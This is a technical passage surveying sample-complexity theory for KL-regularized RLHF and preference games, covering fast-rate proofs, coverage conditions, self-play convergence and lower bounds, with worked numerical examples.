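Ji and colleagues credit the first 1/n rate to work by Tiapkin and colleagues in 2023 on exploration with a maximum-entropy objective, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. In RLHF, theorists had the loss identity before they had the rate. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a single learner with a KL penalty, Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards in [0, 1]. If r⋆ is the true reward, r̂ the fitted one and π̂ the best policy for r̂, their decomposition reads

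V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = E_π⋆[r⋆ − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r⋆] − (1/η) KL(π⋆‖π̂)

Here V is the penalized value and E_π averages over responses from π. The last term is the loss identity again, applied to the fitted reward. For the two-response game with an estimate of 0.75, the three terms are

−0.0366 + 0.0389 − 0.0012 = 0.0011

The first two terms are each linear in the error, but they nearly cancel. Their sum equals the reward error multiplied by the change in policy, which is also proportional to the error. Bounding the two terms separately loses this cancellation and would give a bound of 0.0755 here, almost seventy times the true loss.

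Xiong and colleagues used pessimism to remove the second term, as Ye and colleagues later did for games, and their bound is linear in the error for the same reason. One version of their theorem still contains the negative KL term, but they did not use it to improve the rate.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, traced the earlier slow rates to this kind of separate bounding. They wrote the whole loss as a function of the reward error and expanded it at once. Their central lemma is

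V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ η E_π_f[(r̂ − r⋆)²]

where π_f is the best policy for some reward between r̂ and r⋆. This replaces the largest error over all responses with an average, but the average is over a policy that depends on the labels, so the data must somehow cover it.

Their algorithm does this by collecting data twice. It first samples responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the best policy for that reward. It then samples responses from this new policy and refits the reward on both batches. A first batch of order η²D², where D² is the all-policy extrapolation factor, is enough to bring the reward error below 1/η everywhere. π_f is then at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely to give any response as the policy that produced the second batch. A second batch of order η/ε then reduces the loss to order ε.

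These counts leave out the size of the reward class and factors that depend on the range of rewards, which for Bradley–Terry comparisons include e^B when rewards lie in [0, B]. At η = 5, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the two batches are of order 25,000 and 5,000. Coverage adds to the number of samples here instead of multiplying it, but the second batch requires new data. For a fixed dataset, the 2025 follow-up by Zhao and colleagues first adapts the bound to order ηD²/ε, which is 5 million in the same example. It then uses pessimism to weaken the coverage requirement.

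The follow-up also shows that the rate comes from the curvature of the penalty, not from a property specific to KL. It replaces KL with more strongly curved penalties, such as the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each response's probability. The best policy may then have no closed form, but the loss is still the gap between a curved function and its tangent. For these penalties, the bound involves only the squared error under the reference policy. If the data come from that policy, plain least squares achieves the fast rate with no coverage coefficient.

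### Why η/ε is the limit

In the 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can in general succeed with fewer samples than the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε², up to constants and a factor for the size of the reward class. Their hard problems have two responses whose rewards differ by a small amount c, and the learner does not know which response is better.

Suppose the reference policy gives each response half the time. If a learner can't tell the responses apart, its best choice is to return the reference policy, which by the Taylor formula loses about ηc²/8. This loss equals ε when c is √(8ε/η), and detecting a difference of that size takes on the order of 1/c² = η/(8ε) samples. At η = 5 and ε = 0.001, c is 0.04 and the learner needs roughly 625 samples. Without the penalty, the loss from a mistake is c itself, so the learner must detect a difference of about 0.001, which takes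 on the order of a million samples. With many prompts, the learner must do this for each one, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

In both problems, the difference that is hard to detect is of order 1/√n. The loss from a mistake is c without the penalty and about ηc²/8 with it. The loss is quadratic only while ηc is small, and the slow rate returns when η is too large for the sample size. Zhao and colleagues prove the same lower bound for Bradley–Terry comparisons. The bound also applies to general preference games, because every game with two responses separates as in the example above.

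In games with cyclic preferences, the response can't be analyzed separately from the opponent. In the three-person example of Munos and colleagues, q(A) depends on whether the opponent plays B or C. An error in the fitted preferences therefore changes both the learned opponent and the learned response to it, and a fast rate for the game requires a bound on both changes together.

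## Fast rates without pessimism under unilateral coverage

In a game, an error in the fitted preferences changes a player's response to a given opponent. It also changes the opponent's policy, which changes the player's best response again. An example is the three-person cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and define the payoff, which lies in [−1, 1], as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Each win in the cycle is then worth 1/3, and the regularized equilibrium is uniform at every η.

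Now suppose the learner estimates every preference correctly except A's chance of beating B, which it puts at 0.717 instead of 0.667, an error of 0.1 in the payoff. At η = 5, the fitted best response to a uniform opponent gives A 39% of the time, B 28% and C 33%. But the opponent uses the same fitted preferences, so it also shifts toward A and away from B, which makes C a better response. At the fitted equilibrium, both players give A 34.3% of the time, B 29.2% and C 36.5%, so C gains the most even though the learner made no error about C.

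The loss is still quadratic in the error. When the opponent is fixed at the learned policy π̂, the best response under the fitted payoffs is π̂ itself. The one-player bound ηe²/2 therefore applies, where e is now the largest error in any response's average payoff against π̂. Here e is about 0.034, so the bound on the one-sided gap is 0.0029. The actual gap is 0.0016.

Coverage is the hard part because this bound depends on errors against the learned policy π̂, so the data must cover π̂. Ye and colleagues used pessimism to avoid this requirement but proved only the slow rate. Zhang and colleagues avoided it and kept the fast rate by bounding the gap in terms of errors against the true equilibrium policy π⋆.

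### The plug-in algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm is a plug-in estimator. It fits a payoff function ĝ from a finite class 𝒢 by least squares, with labels of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and returns the equilibrium π̂ = (π̂₁, π̂₂) of the regularized game with payoffs ĝ. Wu and colleagues had analysed a plug-in estimator of this kind in 2025, with coverage measured from the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues assume unilateral coverage instead, in its D² form, with coefficient C_uni. If 𝒢 contains the true payoff function g, then with probability at least 1 − δ

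duality gap of π̂ ≤ constant × (η + η³) C_uni log(|𝒢|/δ) / n

The theorem holds for any zero-sum game with payoffs in [−1, 1], whether or not the payoffs come from preferences.

### Splitting the gap into two KL terms

Let π† be Player 1's best reply to π̂₂ in the true game. What Player 1 can win against π̂₂ beyond the value of the game splits into two differences:

J(π†, π̂₂) − J(π₁⋆, π₂⋆) = [J(π†, π̂₂) − J(π₁⋆, π̂₂)] + [J(π₁⋆, π̂₂) − J(π₁⋆, π₂⋆)]

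In each bracket one player's policy is fixed and the other's is compared with a best reply to it. The loss identity for one-player problems therefore turns both brackets into KL divergences, averaged over prompts:

(1/η) KL(π₁⋆‖π†) + (1/η) KL(π̂₂‖π₂⋆)

The first term arises because π₁⋆ is no longer the best reply once Player 2 has moved away from the equilibrium. The second term is what Player 2 loses by moving while Player 1 stays there. Each term is about 0.0008 in the cycle example.

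The bound on the first term comes from comparing the logits of π₁⋆ and π†. Both are softmax responses to the true payoffs, so their logits differ only because Player 2's policy changes from π₂⋆ to π̂₂. Payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value, so no logit changes by more than η‖π̂₂ − π₂⋆‖₁, where ‖π̂₂ − π₂⋆‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in Player 2's probabilities. The first term is therefore at most (η/2)‖π̂₂ − π₂⋆‖₁².

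In the second term, the logits differ because π̂₁ differs from π₁⋆ and because the fitted payoffs are wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects by adding and subtracting the fitted payoff against π₁⋆, so the remaining payoff error is measured against the equilibrium policy. At a given prompt, let 𝓔 be the largest such error over both players and all responses by the deviating player. The second term is then at most 2η‖π̂₁ − π₁⋆‖₁² + 2η𝓔².

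### Why errors on joint deviations cancel

It remains to show that π̂ is close to π⋆. At one prompt, let d₁ = π̂₁ − π₁⋆ and d₂ = π̂₂ − π₂⋆, so that ‖π̂ − π⋆‖₁ = ‖d₁‖₁ + ‖d₂‖₁.

As the players move away from π⋆, the penalty pulls each of them back increasingly hard. If we multiply the change in each player's pull by that player's shift and add the results, the total is at least (1/2η)‖π̂ − π⋆‖₁². This property, called strong monotonicity, comes entirely from the penalty, because the payoffs cancel as they do in the proof that the equilibrium is unique.

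In the fitted game, neither player can gain by moving away from π̂. If a player can gain by moving away from π̂ in the true game, the reason must be an error in the payoffs. Let E(p, q) be the average of g − ĝ when Player 1 uses p and Player 2 uses q, with the same formula for shifts as for policies. Then

(1/2η)‖π̂ − π⋆‖₁² ≤ E(π̂₁, d₂) − E(d₁, π̂₂)

The right-hand side still involves errors against the learned policies. Substituting π̂₁ = π₁⋆ + d₁ and π̂₂ = π₂⋆ + d₂ gives

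E(π₁⋆, d₂) + E(d₁, d₂) − E(d₁, π₂⋆) − E(d₁, d₂)

The two E(d₁, d₂) terms cancel. They contain the errors on pairs where both players deviate from the equilibrium, and each such error makes one player's deviation look better by exactly as much as it makes the other's look worse. Zhang and colleagues call this property skew-symmetry because the matrix that collects both players' payoffs equals minus its own transpose. Every zero-sum game has it.

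In each term that is left, one player keeps to the equilibrium, so the right-hand side is at most 𝓔‖π̂ − π⋆‖₁. Dividing by the distance gives the stability bound:

‖π̂ − π⋆‖₁ ≤ 2η𝓔

In the cycle example, the learner misjudges one pair by 0.1, and the equilibrium opponent gives the relevant response a third of the time, so 𝓔 is 0.033. The bound on the distance is 0.33, and the actual distance is about 0.17. A large error on a pair matters little if the equilibrium rarely gives either response. If it gives each one time in a thousand, an error of 0.5 on that pair alone makes 𝓔 only 0.0005.

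### Where η³ comes from

The two KL terms together are at most (5η/2)‖π̂ − π⋆‖₁² + 2η𝓔². Inserting the stability bound gives

one-sided gap ≤ (2η + 10η³) × average of 𝓔² over prompts

The duality gap adds a second such term for the other player. The 2η term comes directly from errors in the payoffs and is linear in η, as in the one-player problem. The η³ term comes from feedback. The policies can move a distance proportional to η, squaring that distance gives η², and converting it to a loss adds another factor of η.

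Only the first KL term needs the η³. By the loss identity, the inequality behind the stability bound becomes an equality if its left-hand side is replaced with

(1/η) × [KL(π̂‖π⋆) + KL(π⋆‖π̂)], summed over the players

This sum, which includes the second KL term, is at most 2η𝓔². The constant then falls from 2η + 10η³ to 2η + 2η³. The remaining 2η³ term measures how much Player 1 can exploit an opponent who has moved.

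Either way, the bound can be very loose. In the cycle example, 2η + 10η³ is 1,260, so the bound is 1.4, while the actual gap is 0.0016. Even the reference policy, which needs no data, has a gap of at most 1. The simpler bound of 0.0029 was much closer, but it used errors against the learned policy. The η³ term arises because Zhang and colleagues use a coverage condition that does not involve the learned policy.

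### From squared error to sample size

The last, statistical step bounds the average of 𝓔² by C_uni times the average squared error of ĝ on the data distribution. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05 in each of the two steps that bound this squared error, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 740/n on it.

These constants allow a rough comparison with Ye and colleagues' theorem on pessimism. The table gives the number of preference comparisons that guarantee a given one-sided gap when both coverage coefficients are 10. Gaps and η are stated for payoffs in [0, 1], which makes η twice its value for payoffs in [−1, 1].

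| One-sided gap | Pessimism, any η | Plug-in, η = 2 | Plug-in, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 540,000 | 440,000 | 46 million |
| 0.01 | 54 million | 4.4 million | 460 million |
| 0.001 | 5.4 billion | 44 million | 4.6 billion |

At η = 10, the plug-in guarantee requires fewer comparisons only for gaps of about 0.001 or less. This calculation also favors the plug-in estimator, because C_uni is at least as large as the coefficient of Ye and colleagues for the same data.

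C_uni can be far larger than a density ratio. In an example with one prompt and 1,000 responses, suppose the equilibrium is uniform, the data are spread evenly over all ordered pairs, and the learner estimates every pair separately. Each pair makes up a millionth of the data, so D² is a million for every pair and C_uni is also a million. But if one player always gives the same response and the other plays the equilibrium, each pair they produce is only 1,000 times as frequent as in the data. The proof only needs to transfer an average squared error from the data to such deviations, and a density ratio of 1,000 would be enough for that.

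### Lower bounds and cancellation

Pessimism and cancellation both remove the need for data on the learned policy. The pessimistic argument uses only the lower bound, so it works at any η and even without a KL penalty. With the plug-in estimator, the learner may overestimate the value of π̂. The KL penalty limits how far such errors can shift the players' policies, and the zero-sum structure cancels the errors on joint deviations.

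The second argument requires a finite η, because the factor η + η³ grows without limit as the penalty weakens, and the guarantee disappears. For finite η, it gives the fast rate without any data-dependent pessimism, so pessimism about poorly covered responses can't explain the faster rate. Weaker data requirements don't explain it either, since both theorems require coverage of unilateral deviations.

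### Solving the fitted game by self-play

Solving the fitted game exactly may be expensive when there are many prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse a self-play algorithm. Both players start at the reference policy. In round t, starting from t = 0, Player 1 computes f_t(y), the average fitted payoff of each response y against Player 2's current policy, and updates

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−w) × π_ref(y)^w × exp(wη f_t(y)), with w = 2/(t + 2)

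The step size is wη = 2η/(t + 2). Player 2 does the same with −f_t.

The best response to the current opponent is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(ηf_t(y)), so the new policy is a weighted geometric mean of the old policy and that best response. In the first round w = 1, so each player moves all the way to the best response to the reference policy. Later steps get smaller. After T rounds, each policy is the softmax response to a weighted average of the opponent's past policies, in which round t has weight proportional to t + 1. In the cycle example, C's probability is 33%, 38% and 39% after the first three updates, and then approaches its fitted equilibrium value of 36.5%.

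The convergence proof follows V_t, the sum over both players of the KL divergence from the fitted equilibrium to the current policy. Each round satisfies

V_{t+1} ≤ (1 − w)V_t + 4(wη)²

The first part comes from the penalty, and the second is the error from taking a finite step. With the chosen w, V_T is at most 16η²/(T + 1). The distance between the last policies and the fitted equilibrium is then at most 8η/√(T + 1), and the duality gap changes by at most three times that distance. Self-play therefore adds at most 24η/√(T + 1) to the statistical error. At η = 5, bringing this bound below 0.01 takes 144 million rounds, and matching a statistical error of order 1/n takes order n² rounds. The KL divergence falls as 1/T, but the proof introduces a square root when it converts the divergence into a distance.

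The guarantee applies to the last policy, whereas classical results on self-play often concern an average over all rounds. For language models, averaging would mean storing every intermediate model or training another one to imitate the mixture. The proof also needs no lower limit on the reference policy's probabilities. Every policy during self-play stays within a factor of e^(2η) of the reference on each response, which keeps the penalty from changing abruptly.

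The algorithm still requires the learner to find the best-fitting function in 𝒢, compute the average payoff of every response to every prompt, and apply each update exactly. A language model has far too many possible responses for this to be feasible. A developer would have to sample responses and approximate the update by gradient training, and the theorem does not bound the resulting errors. The coverage condition is also unchanged.

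### Games with several steps

Three further papers from 2026 extend the approach. Like *Beyond Pessimism*, they are theoretical, and their main texts report no experiments.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games with H steps. Such games could model a conversation with several turns or a task that involves tools. At each step both players act, Player 1 receives a reward in [0, 1], Player 2 receives the negative of that reward, and both incur KL penalties. Their actions also affect the next state.

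Their algorithm, Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium (ROSE), works backward from the last step. At each step it fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state by least squares, solves the fitted regularized game, and passes the resulting value back to the step before. The function class must contain the correct target for every value estimate the algorithm produces, which is a stronger assumption than containing the true payoffs. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the duality gap is

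(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) C_uni log(|𝒬|/δ) / n

where 𝒬 is the function class and n counts whole trajectories. Going from one step to ten multiplies the first term by 100,000 and the second by a billion. A self-play version, Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent (SOS-MD), adds an optimization error of order ηH⁴/√T. Ten steps then require about 100 million times as many rounds as one step for the same accuracy.

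The theorem also has a side condition:

η ≤ 1 / (4H²(1 + log(1/p)/η))

Here p is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. Multiplying out gives η + log(1/p) ≤ 1/(4H²), and the right-hand side is at most 0.25. If the reference policy ever randomizes between actions, p is at most 1/2 and log(1/p) is at least 0.69, so only a deterministic reference policy can satisfy the condition. In that case any other action incurs an infinite penalty, so both players must copy the reference and there is nothing to learn. As stated, the theorem does not establish the fast rate for any multi-step game in which the players have a choice.

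A different proof might remove the condition. The log(1/p) comes from a bound on future values that allows a penalty of up to log(1/p)/η at every step. But the equilibrium value can't exceed the number of remaining steps, because Player 2 could always switch to the reference policy and incur no penalty. Chen and colleagues do not use this fact to avoid the condition.

In *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nayak, Yang and colleagues study the online counterpart, in which the learner collects its own data and adds optimistic bonuses to encourage exploration. They prove two bounds on regret, the total shortfall over T rounds. One is logarithmic in T with a factor proportional to η, and the other is of order √T without that factor.

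### More players and shared interests

The skew-symmetry argument fails when one player's gain is not the other's loss. Suppose two players choose between two responses, each earning 1 if their responses match and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy is uniform. At η = 5 this game has three regularized equilibria, in which both players give the first response 0.7%, 50% or 99.3% of the time. A small error can change which equilibrium the learner finds, so no stability bound like the one above can hold. But all three have zero gap, so finding any of them is enough if the goal is only a small gap.

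Chen and Zhang use this for general-sum games, where each of m players has a separate reward in [0, 1]. Their algorithm, General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE), fits every player's reward by least squares and returns a regularized equilibrium of the fitted game. Each player's gap is the sum of the error in the value of the player's best response and the error in the value of the learned policy. To first order, the first error is minus the average reward error under π̂ and the second is plus the same average, so they cancel. The remainder is at most ηe²/2, where e is the largest error against the other players' learned policies.

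This is the one-player bound from the start of the cycle example. The fast rate therefore does not depend on the game being zero-sum. In the two-player theorem, skew-symmetry determines which errors count, by replacing the learned policy with the equilibrium policy. Without it, Chen and Zhang use the softmax formula, which implies that no learned policy gives a response more than e^η times as often as the reference. Data that cover one player's deviations from the reference policy are then enough, at the cost of a factor of e^η for each of the other m − 1 players. Their theorem rounds this up:

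total gap ≤ constant × mη e^(ηm) C_uni log(|𝒬|/δ) / n

C_uni is now a density ratio relative to the reference policy. With two players and η = 5, the proof gives a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, and the rounded version gives e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

No efficient method is known for computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. Chen and Zhang therefore propose a second algorithm, General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent, which averages the players' joint behaviour over many rounds of self-play. The result approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution from which no player would gain by switching to a policy fixed in advance. They prove only the slow rate for this algorithm, even though the penalty is the same. Averaging over rounds makes the players' responses correlated, and a player who deviates breaks that correlation. The two first-order errors are then averages over different distributions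 and no longer cancel. The paper does not show that the slow rate is unavoidable for this algorithm, but in these proofs the penalty's curvature gives the fast rate only when the first-order errors cancel.

An equilibrium is easier to find in some structured games, such as α-potential games, where a single function of all the policies tracks the gain from any one player's deviation to within α. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, first analyse the exact equilibrium of the fitted game and obtain nearly the same bound as for GANE, with e^(η(m−1)) in place of e^(ηm). They then analyse an algorithm that updates each player independently for T rounds and returns the policies from a randomly chosen round. This adds an optimization error of order m√m/√T and a bias of mα. Reaching the fast rate takes at least n² rounds, and more data does not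 reduce the bias.

How much this helps depends on the preferences. A preference game with two responses separates into two one-player problems, so the sum of the players' separate objectives is an exact potential and α is zero. In the three-response cycle with payoffs in [0, 1], however, four successive deviations can return both players to their starting policies while the deviating players' gains add up to 1. A potential function must return to its starting value, so the four tracking errors add up to at least 1 and α is at least 1/4. The bias for two players is then at least 1/2, which exceeds the total of 1/3 that two players who always answer A could gain by deviating, before penalties. The guarantee for independent updates is therefore uninformative for this cycle.

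## Coverage measured from the reference policy

Unilateral coverage depends on the unknown equilibrium, but developers can sample from the reference policy as often as they like. The KL penalty lets them measure coverage from the reference because it limits how much more often a regularized policy can give a response than the reference does. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues used this limit to prove the fast rate for preference games without using pessimism, but the sample size their result requires grows exponentially with η.

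### How far a regularized policy can move

A regularized best response gives y with probability π_ref(y) exp(ηq(y))/Z, where q(y) is the win rate of y against the opponent. If payoffs lie in [0, 1], exp(ηq(y)) lies between 1 and e^η. Z is the average of these exponentials under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−η) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ e^η

With the KL penalty and payoffs in [0, 1], the best-response policy against any opponent, under any preference model, gives each response at most e^η times as often as the reference policy does. This limit is about 2.7 times at η = 1, 148 times at η = 5, and 22,000 times at η = 10. With payoffs in [−1, 1], it is e^(2η). The limit also applies to every candidate equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy is the best response to itself. Without the penalty there is no limit, since an equilibrium policy may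 always give a response that the reference gives once in a million samples.

The limit is often loose. In the earlier game where people prefer A to B 70% of the time, the two ratios at η = 5 are 1.46 and 0.54. The ratio also can't exceed 1/π_ref(y), because a probability can't exceed one. If the reference gives ten responses equally often, no ratio exceeds 10, so the e^η limit is useful only when η is below about 2.3.

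Suppose both responses in every record come from the reference policy. Any two regularized policies produce a given pair of responses at most e^(2η) times as often as the data do, so the average squared error of the fitted preferences under those policies is at most e^(2η) times the error on the data. This bound applies to the true equilibrium, the learned policy and the best reply to the learned policy, even though the learner can't compute all of them. It does not apply to an opponent who always gives one rare response, but the KL penalty makes that a poor reply.

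Response length does not matter as long as the whole response earns a single payoff in [0, 1]. If a single decision-maker instead earns a reward in [0, 1] at each of H steps, and each action fully determines the next state, the limit for a whole trajectory is e^(ηH). Liu (2026) points out in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) multiplies a separate ratio for every step, which gives e^(ηH(H+1)). For H = 5 and η = 1, the result is about 10¹³ instead of 148.

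Chance in the environment, such as a user's unpredictable reply, can make the ratio unbounded. Liu proves a weaker guarantee for this case. H is now the effective number of steps, and an event with probability p under the optimal policy has probability at least e^(−2.75ηH) p^(1+6ηH) under the reference. With ηH = 0.1, an event that occurs in 1% of optimal trajectories occurs in at least 0.048% of reference trajectories.

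### The theorem of Wu and colleagues

The algorithm is the plug-in estimator, with a maximum-likelihood fit over N candidate preference models. Theorem 3 of Wu and colleagues guarantees a one-sided gap of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ 8η(e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) × C log(N/δ)/ε

C is the reference coverage coefficient, which equals 1 when both responses come from π_ref. The paper defines C using the frequencies observed in the dataset. Taken literally, this definition makes C infinite whenever the reference policy can give a response that the dataset lacks, which is always true of a language model. However, the proof needs only the probabilities with which the behaviour policies give each response, and C can be finite if it is defined with those instead.

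The proof starts by giving both policies in the comparison the same opponent. Let π̃₂ be the opponent's best reply to the learned policy π̂ in the true game, and let π̃₁ be the best reply to π̃₂. The equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against π̃₂, and π̃₁ scores at least as much, so

gap of π̂ ≤ J(π̃₁, π̃₂) − J(π̂, π̃₂)

This is a one-player problem with π̃₂ as a fixed opponent. The learned policy solves a slightly different problem, with fitted preferences and with π̂ as the opponent. The lemma that Zhao and colleagues proved for rewards bounds the loss by η times the average squared difference between the win rates in the two problems. Wu and colleagues split that difference into two parts:

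- **Error in the fitted preferences against π̃₂.** Moving this error to pairs of reference responses costs a factor of e^(2η).
- **Change of opponent from π̃₂ to π̂.** Both are softmax replies to π̂, one under the true preferences and one under the fitted ones, so this part also comes from the fitting error. The proof bounds it through the constants Z and picks up a factor of e^η at several steps. The total is 2ηe^(4η), or 4η²e^(8η) after squaring.

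Maximum likelihood keeps the average squared error on the data distribution below 4 log(N/δ)/n, which gives the fast rate.

The factor in front of C log(N/δ)/ε is about 95,000 at η = 1 and about 10²¹ at η = 5. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and η = 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 requires 16 million comparisons. The reference policy has a gap of at most 0.125 without any data.

Wu and colleagues also prove a version for Bradley–Terry preferences, with a factor of 6ηe^(2η+1), which is about 120 at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 5. This factor is smaller because a reward does not depend on an opponent, so there is no counterpart to the change from π̃₂ to π̂. The theorem measures error in penalized reward. It assumes rewards in [0, 1], so no response can beat another with probability above 73%.

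### How much of the exponential is necessary

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factors are fundamental. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) reduce the factor for online learning, where the learner collects new comparisons as it goes, from ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η) to ηe^η. They use a more direct proof that compares π̂ with the best reply to it.

The same idea works for a fixed dataset. The learned policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, and the two penalties cancel, so J(π̂, π̂) = 1/2. The gap is therefore J(π̂, π̂) − J(π̂, π̃₂), and the loss identity turns this into

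gap of π̂ = (1/η) KL(π̂‖π̃₂)

Both policies are softmax replies to π̂, so their logits differ only by η times the fitting error. The Taylor formula bounds the gap by η/2 times an average squared error. One response in each pair comes from π̂ and the other from a softmax policy between π̂ and π̃₂, so moving to reference pairs costs e^(2η). The required sample size becomes

n ≥ 2ηe^(2η) × C log(N/δ)/ε

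| η | Factor in Theorem 3 | Factor from the direct proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 230 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.3 billion | 220 |
| 5 | 10²¹ | 220,000 |
| 10 | 2 × 10³⁹ | 10 billion |

At η = 1, the gap of 0.1 now requires about 2,500 comparisons instead of 16 million.

An example adapted from a one-player construction by Liu shows that the plug-in estimator can't avoid exponential growth altogether. Let η = 40, and suppose the reference gives one response, M, 99.95% of the time and spreads the remaining 0.05% evenly over 1,000 rare responses. Each rare response beats M 25% of the time, and the rare responses tie with one another. The learner can take the ties as given, but it has to estimate from the data whether each rare response's win rate against M is 25% or 75%.

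A million comparisons of responses sampled from the reference policy include, on average, one between M and each rare response. By luck, about 110 of the rare responses win more often than they lose, and the learner estimates their win rate at 75%. The reference policy produces one of these 110 responses about 0.006% of the time. The fitted equilibrium multiplies their odds against M by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it produces one of them more than half the time. The learned policy has a gap of about 0.26, while the reference policy has almost none.

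The coverage coefficient in this example is 1, so poor coverage of the reference does not cause the failure. The same failure occurs at other large values of η if the total probability of the rare responses shrinks as e^(−η/4). The number of comparisons that the plug-in estimator needs can therefore grow at least as fast as e^(η/4) log N.

### Experiments with six responses

Wu and colleagues ran all their experiments in the online setting. Each prompt and each of the six fixed responses is a random vector of five numbers between 0 and 1, and a random 5 × 5 × 5 array of coefficients determines the preferences. The main experiment, at η = 1, compares greedy sampling, the plug-in method, with methods that explore by favouring uncertain responses. Over five repetitions, the total loss grows at a similar rate for all methods and ends slightly higher for greedy sampling. In an appendix, greedy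 sampling converges at η = 1, 2 and 3.

This test is easy because most win rates lie within a few percentage points of one half. Each win rate is a sum of 125 positive terms divided by the total of that sum and another of the same kind. If all the win rates lay between 45% and 55%, the reference policy would have a gap of at most 0.00125 at η = 1 before any learning. The experiments include no fixed dataset, poorly covered responses, pessimistic method or language model, so they do not test Theorem 3.

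Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of η, from 0.5 to 2,000, in an online problem with numerical rewards, three prompts and three responses. Greedy sampling had much lower total loss than an algorithm with an explicit exploration bonus at small and moderate η. It had higher loss at large η, because the greedy policy can concentrate on a poor response and stop sampling the others.

### What each coverage assumption costs

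Wu and colleagues had already given a pessimism-free offline guarantee for preference games with KL penalties, which are a type of KL-regularized game. Six months later, in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues described their own theorem as, to their knowledge, the first such guarantee for KL-regularized games. The later theorem extends to zero-sum games that do not come from preferences and adds a bound that is polynomial in η, but it assumes unilateral coverage.

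That assumption is expensive when the data come from the reference policy. Take one prompt with K possible responses, and let the learner estimate every ordered pair separately. The extrapolation factor D² at a pair is then 1/(π_ref(y)π_ref(y′)). If one player always gives y and the other plays the equilibrium policy π⋆, the average of D² is

(1/π_ref(y)) × Σ π⋆(y′)/π_ref(y′)

Under unilateral coverage, the deviating player can choose any response, including the rarest. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, the coefficient C_uni contains the factor 1/p. It also contains a sum of K terms, one per response. The density-ratio limit makes each term at least e^(−η), so the sum is at least Ke^(−η). If π⋆ equals π_ref, the sum is exactly K and C_uni = K/p. In that case, with 1,000 responses, the rarest of which appears once in a million samples, C_uni is a billion. The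 reference coverage coefficient for the same data is 1. Using the fact that the win rates of y over y′ and y′ over y sum to one would only halve C_uni.

The factor 1/p appears because Zhang and colleagues bound a change in policy by the largest error on any response, so an error on a rare response counts in full even if both players hardly ever give it. The direct proof above instead weights each error by how often a regularized policy gives the response, and the density-ratio limit controls those weights.

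Chen and Zhang's condition for general-sum games keeps the factor 1/p because it allows one player to deviate from the reference policy in any way. The table compares the three theorems for two players when all data come from the reference policy.

| | What the data must represent | Coefficient | Growth with η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Two reference responses | 1 | ηe^(2η) + 4η³e^(8η) |
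| Zhang and colleagues | An equilibrium response and any other | K/p if π⋆ = π_ref | η + η³ |
| Chen and Zhang | A reference response and any other | 1/p | ηe^(2η) |

Zhang and colleagues use payoffs in [−1, 1], while the other two papers use [0, 1]. After converting to [0, 1], and with a million candidate models, Theorem 3 requires less data than Zhang and colleagues' theorem if C_uni is above about 1,900 at η = 1, or above 10¹⁷ at η = 5. The direct proof lowers the η = 5 threshold to about 60, and at η = 1 it requires less data even when C_uni is 1. When π⋆ = π_ref, eight equally likely responses already give C_uni = 64, so coverage measured from the reference usually gives the better guarantee for reference data at moderate η.

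In the online setting, the exponential can be removed by assuming that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by d features and lets an unknown d × d matrix determine the preferences, which may be cyclic. The total loss over T rounds grows as ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min, where C_min measures the exploration policy's variation in the direction where it varies least. This is linear in η, but 1/C_min is at least d and can be far larger if the responses vary little in some direction.

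Their proof also starts from the fact that π̂ wins half its comparisons against itself, in both the fitted game and the true one. Fitting errors therefore matter only to the extent that the best reply differs from π̂, and the gap is at most the error times the distance between those two policies. The penalty keeps the squared distance below 2η times the gap. Together, these bounds limit the gap to 2η times the squared error. The argument works for any strongly curved penalty, not only KL. Lee and colleagues leave the fixed-dataset version to future work.

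### When the data miss a response

Wu and colleagues' theorem requires the data to cover the reference policy, not just an equilibrium policy. It therefore does not contradict the four-response counterexample, in which no learner can distinguish two possible games because the data never contain response D.

The counterexample fails if the data come from the reference policy. If the reference never gives D, the penalty removes D from the game. If the reference gives D 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly, 10,000 comparisons include about 65 between A and D. A wins about half of these in one game and none in the other, so the learner can easily tell the games apart.

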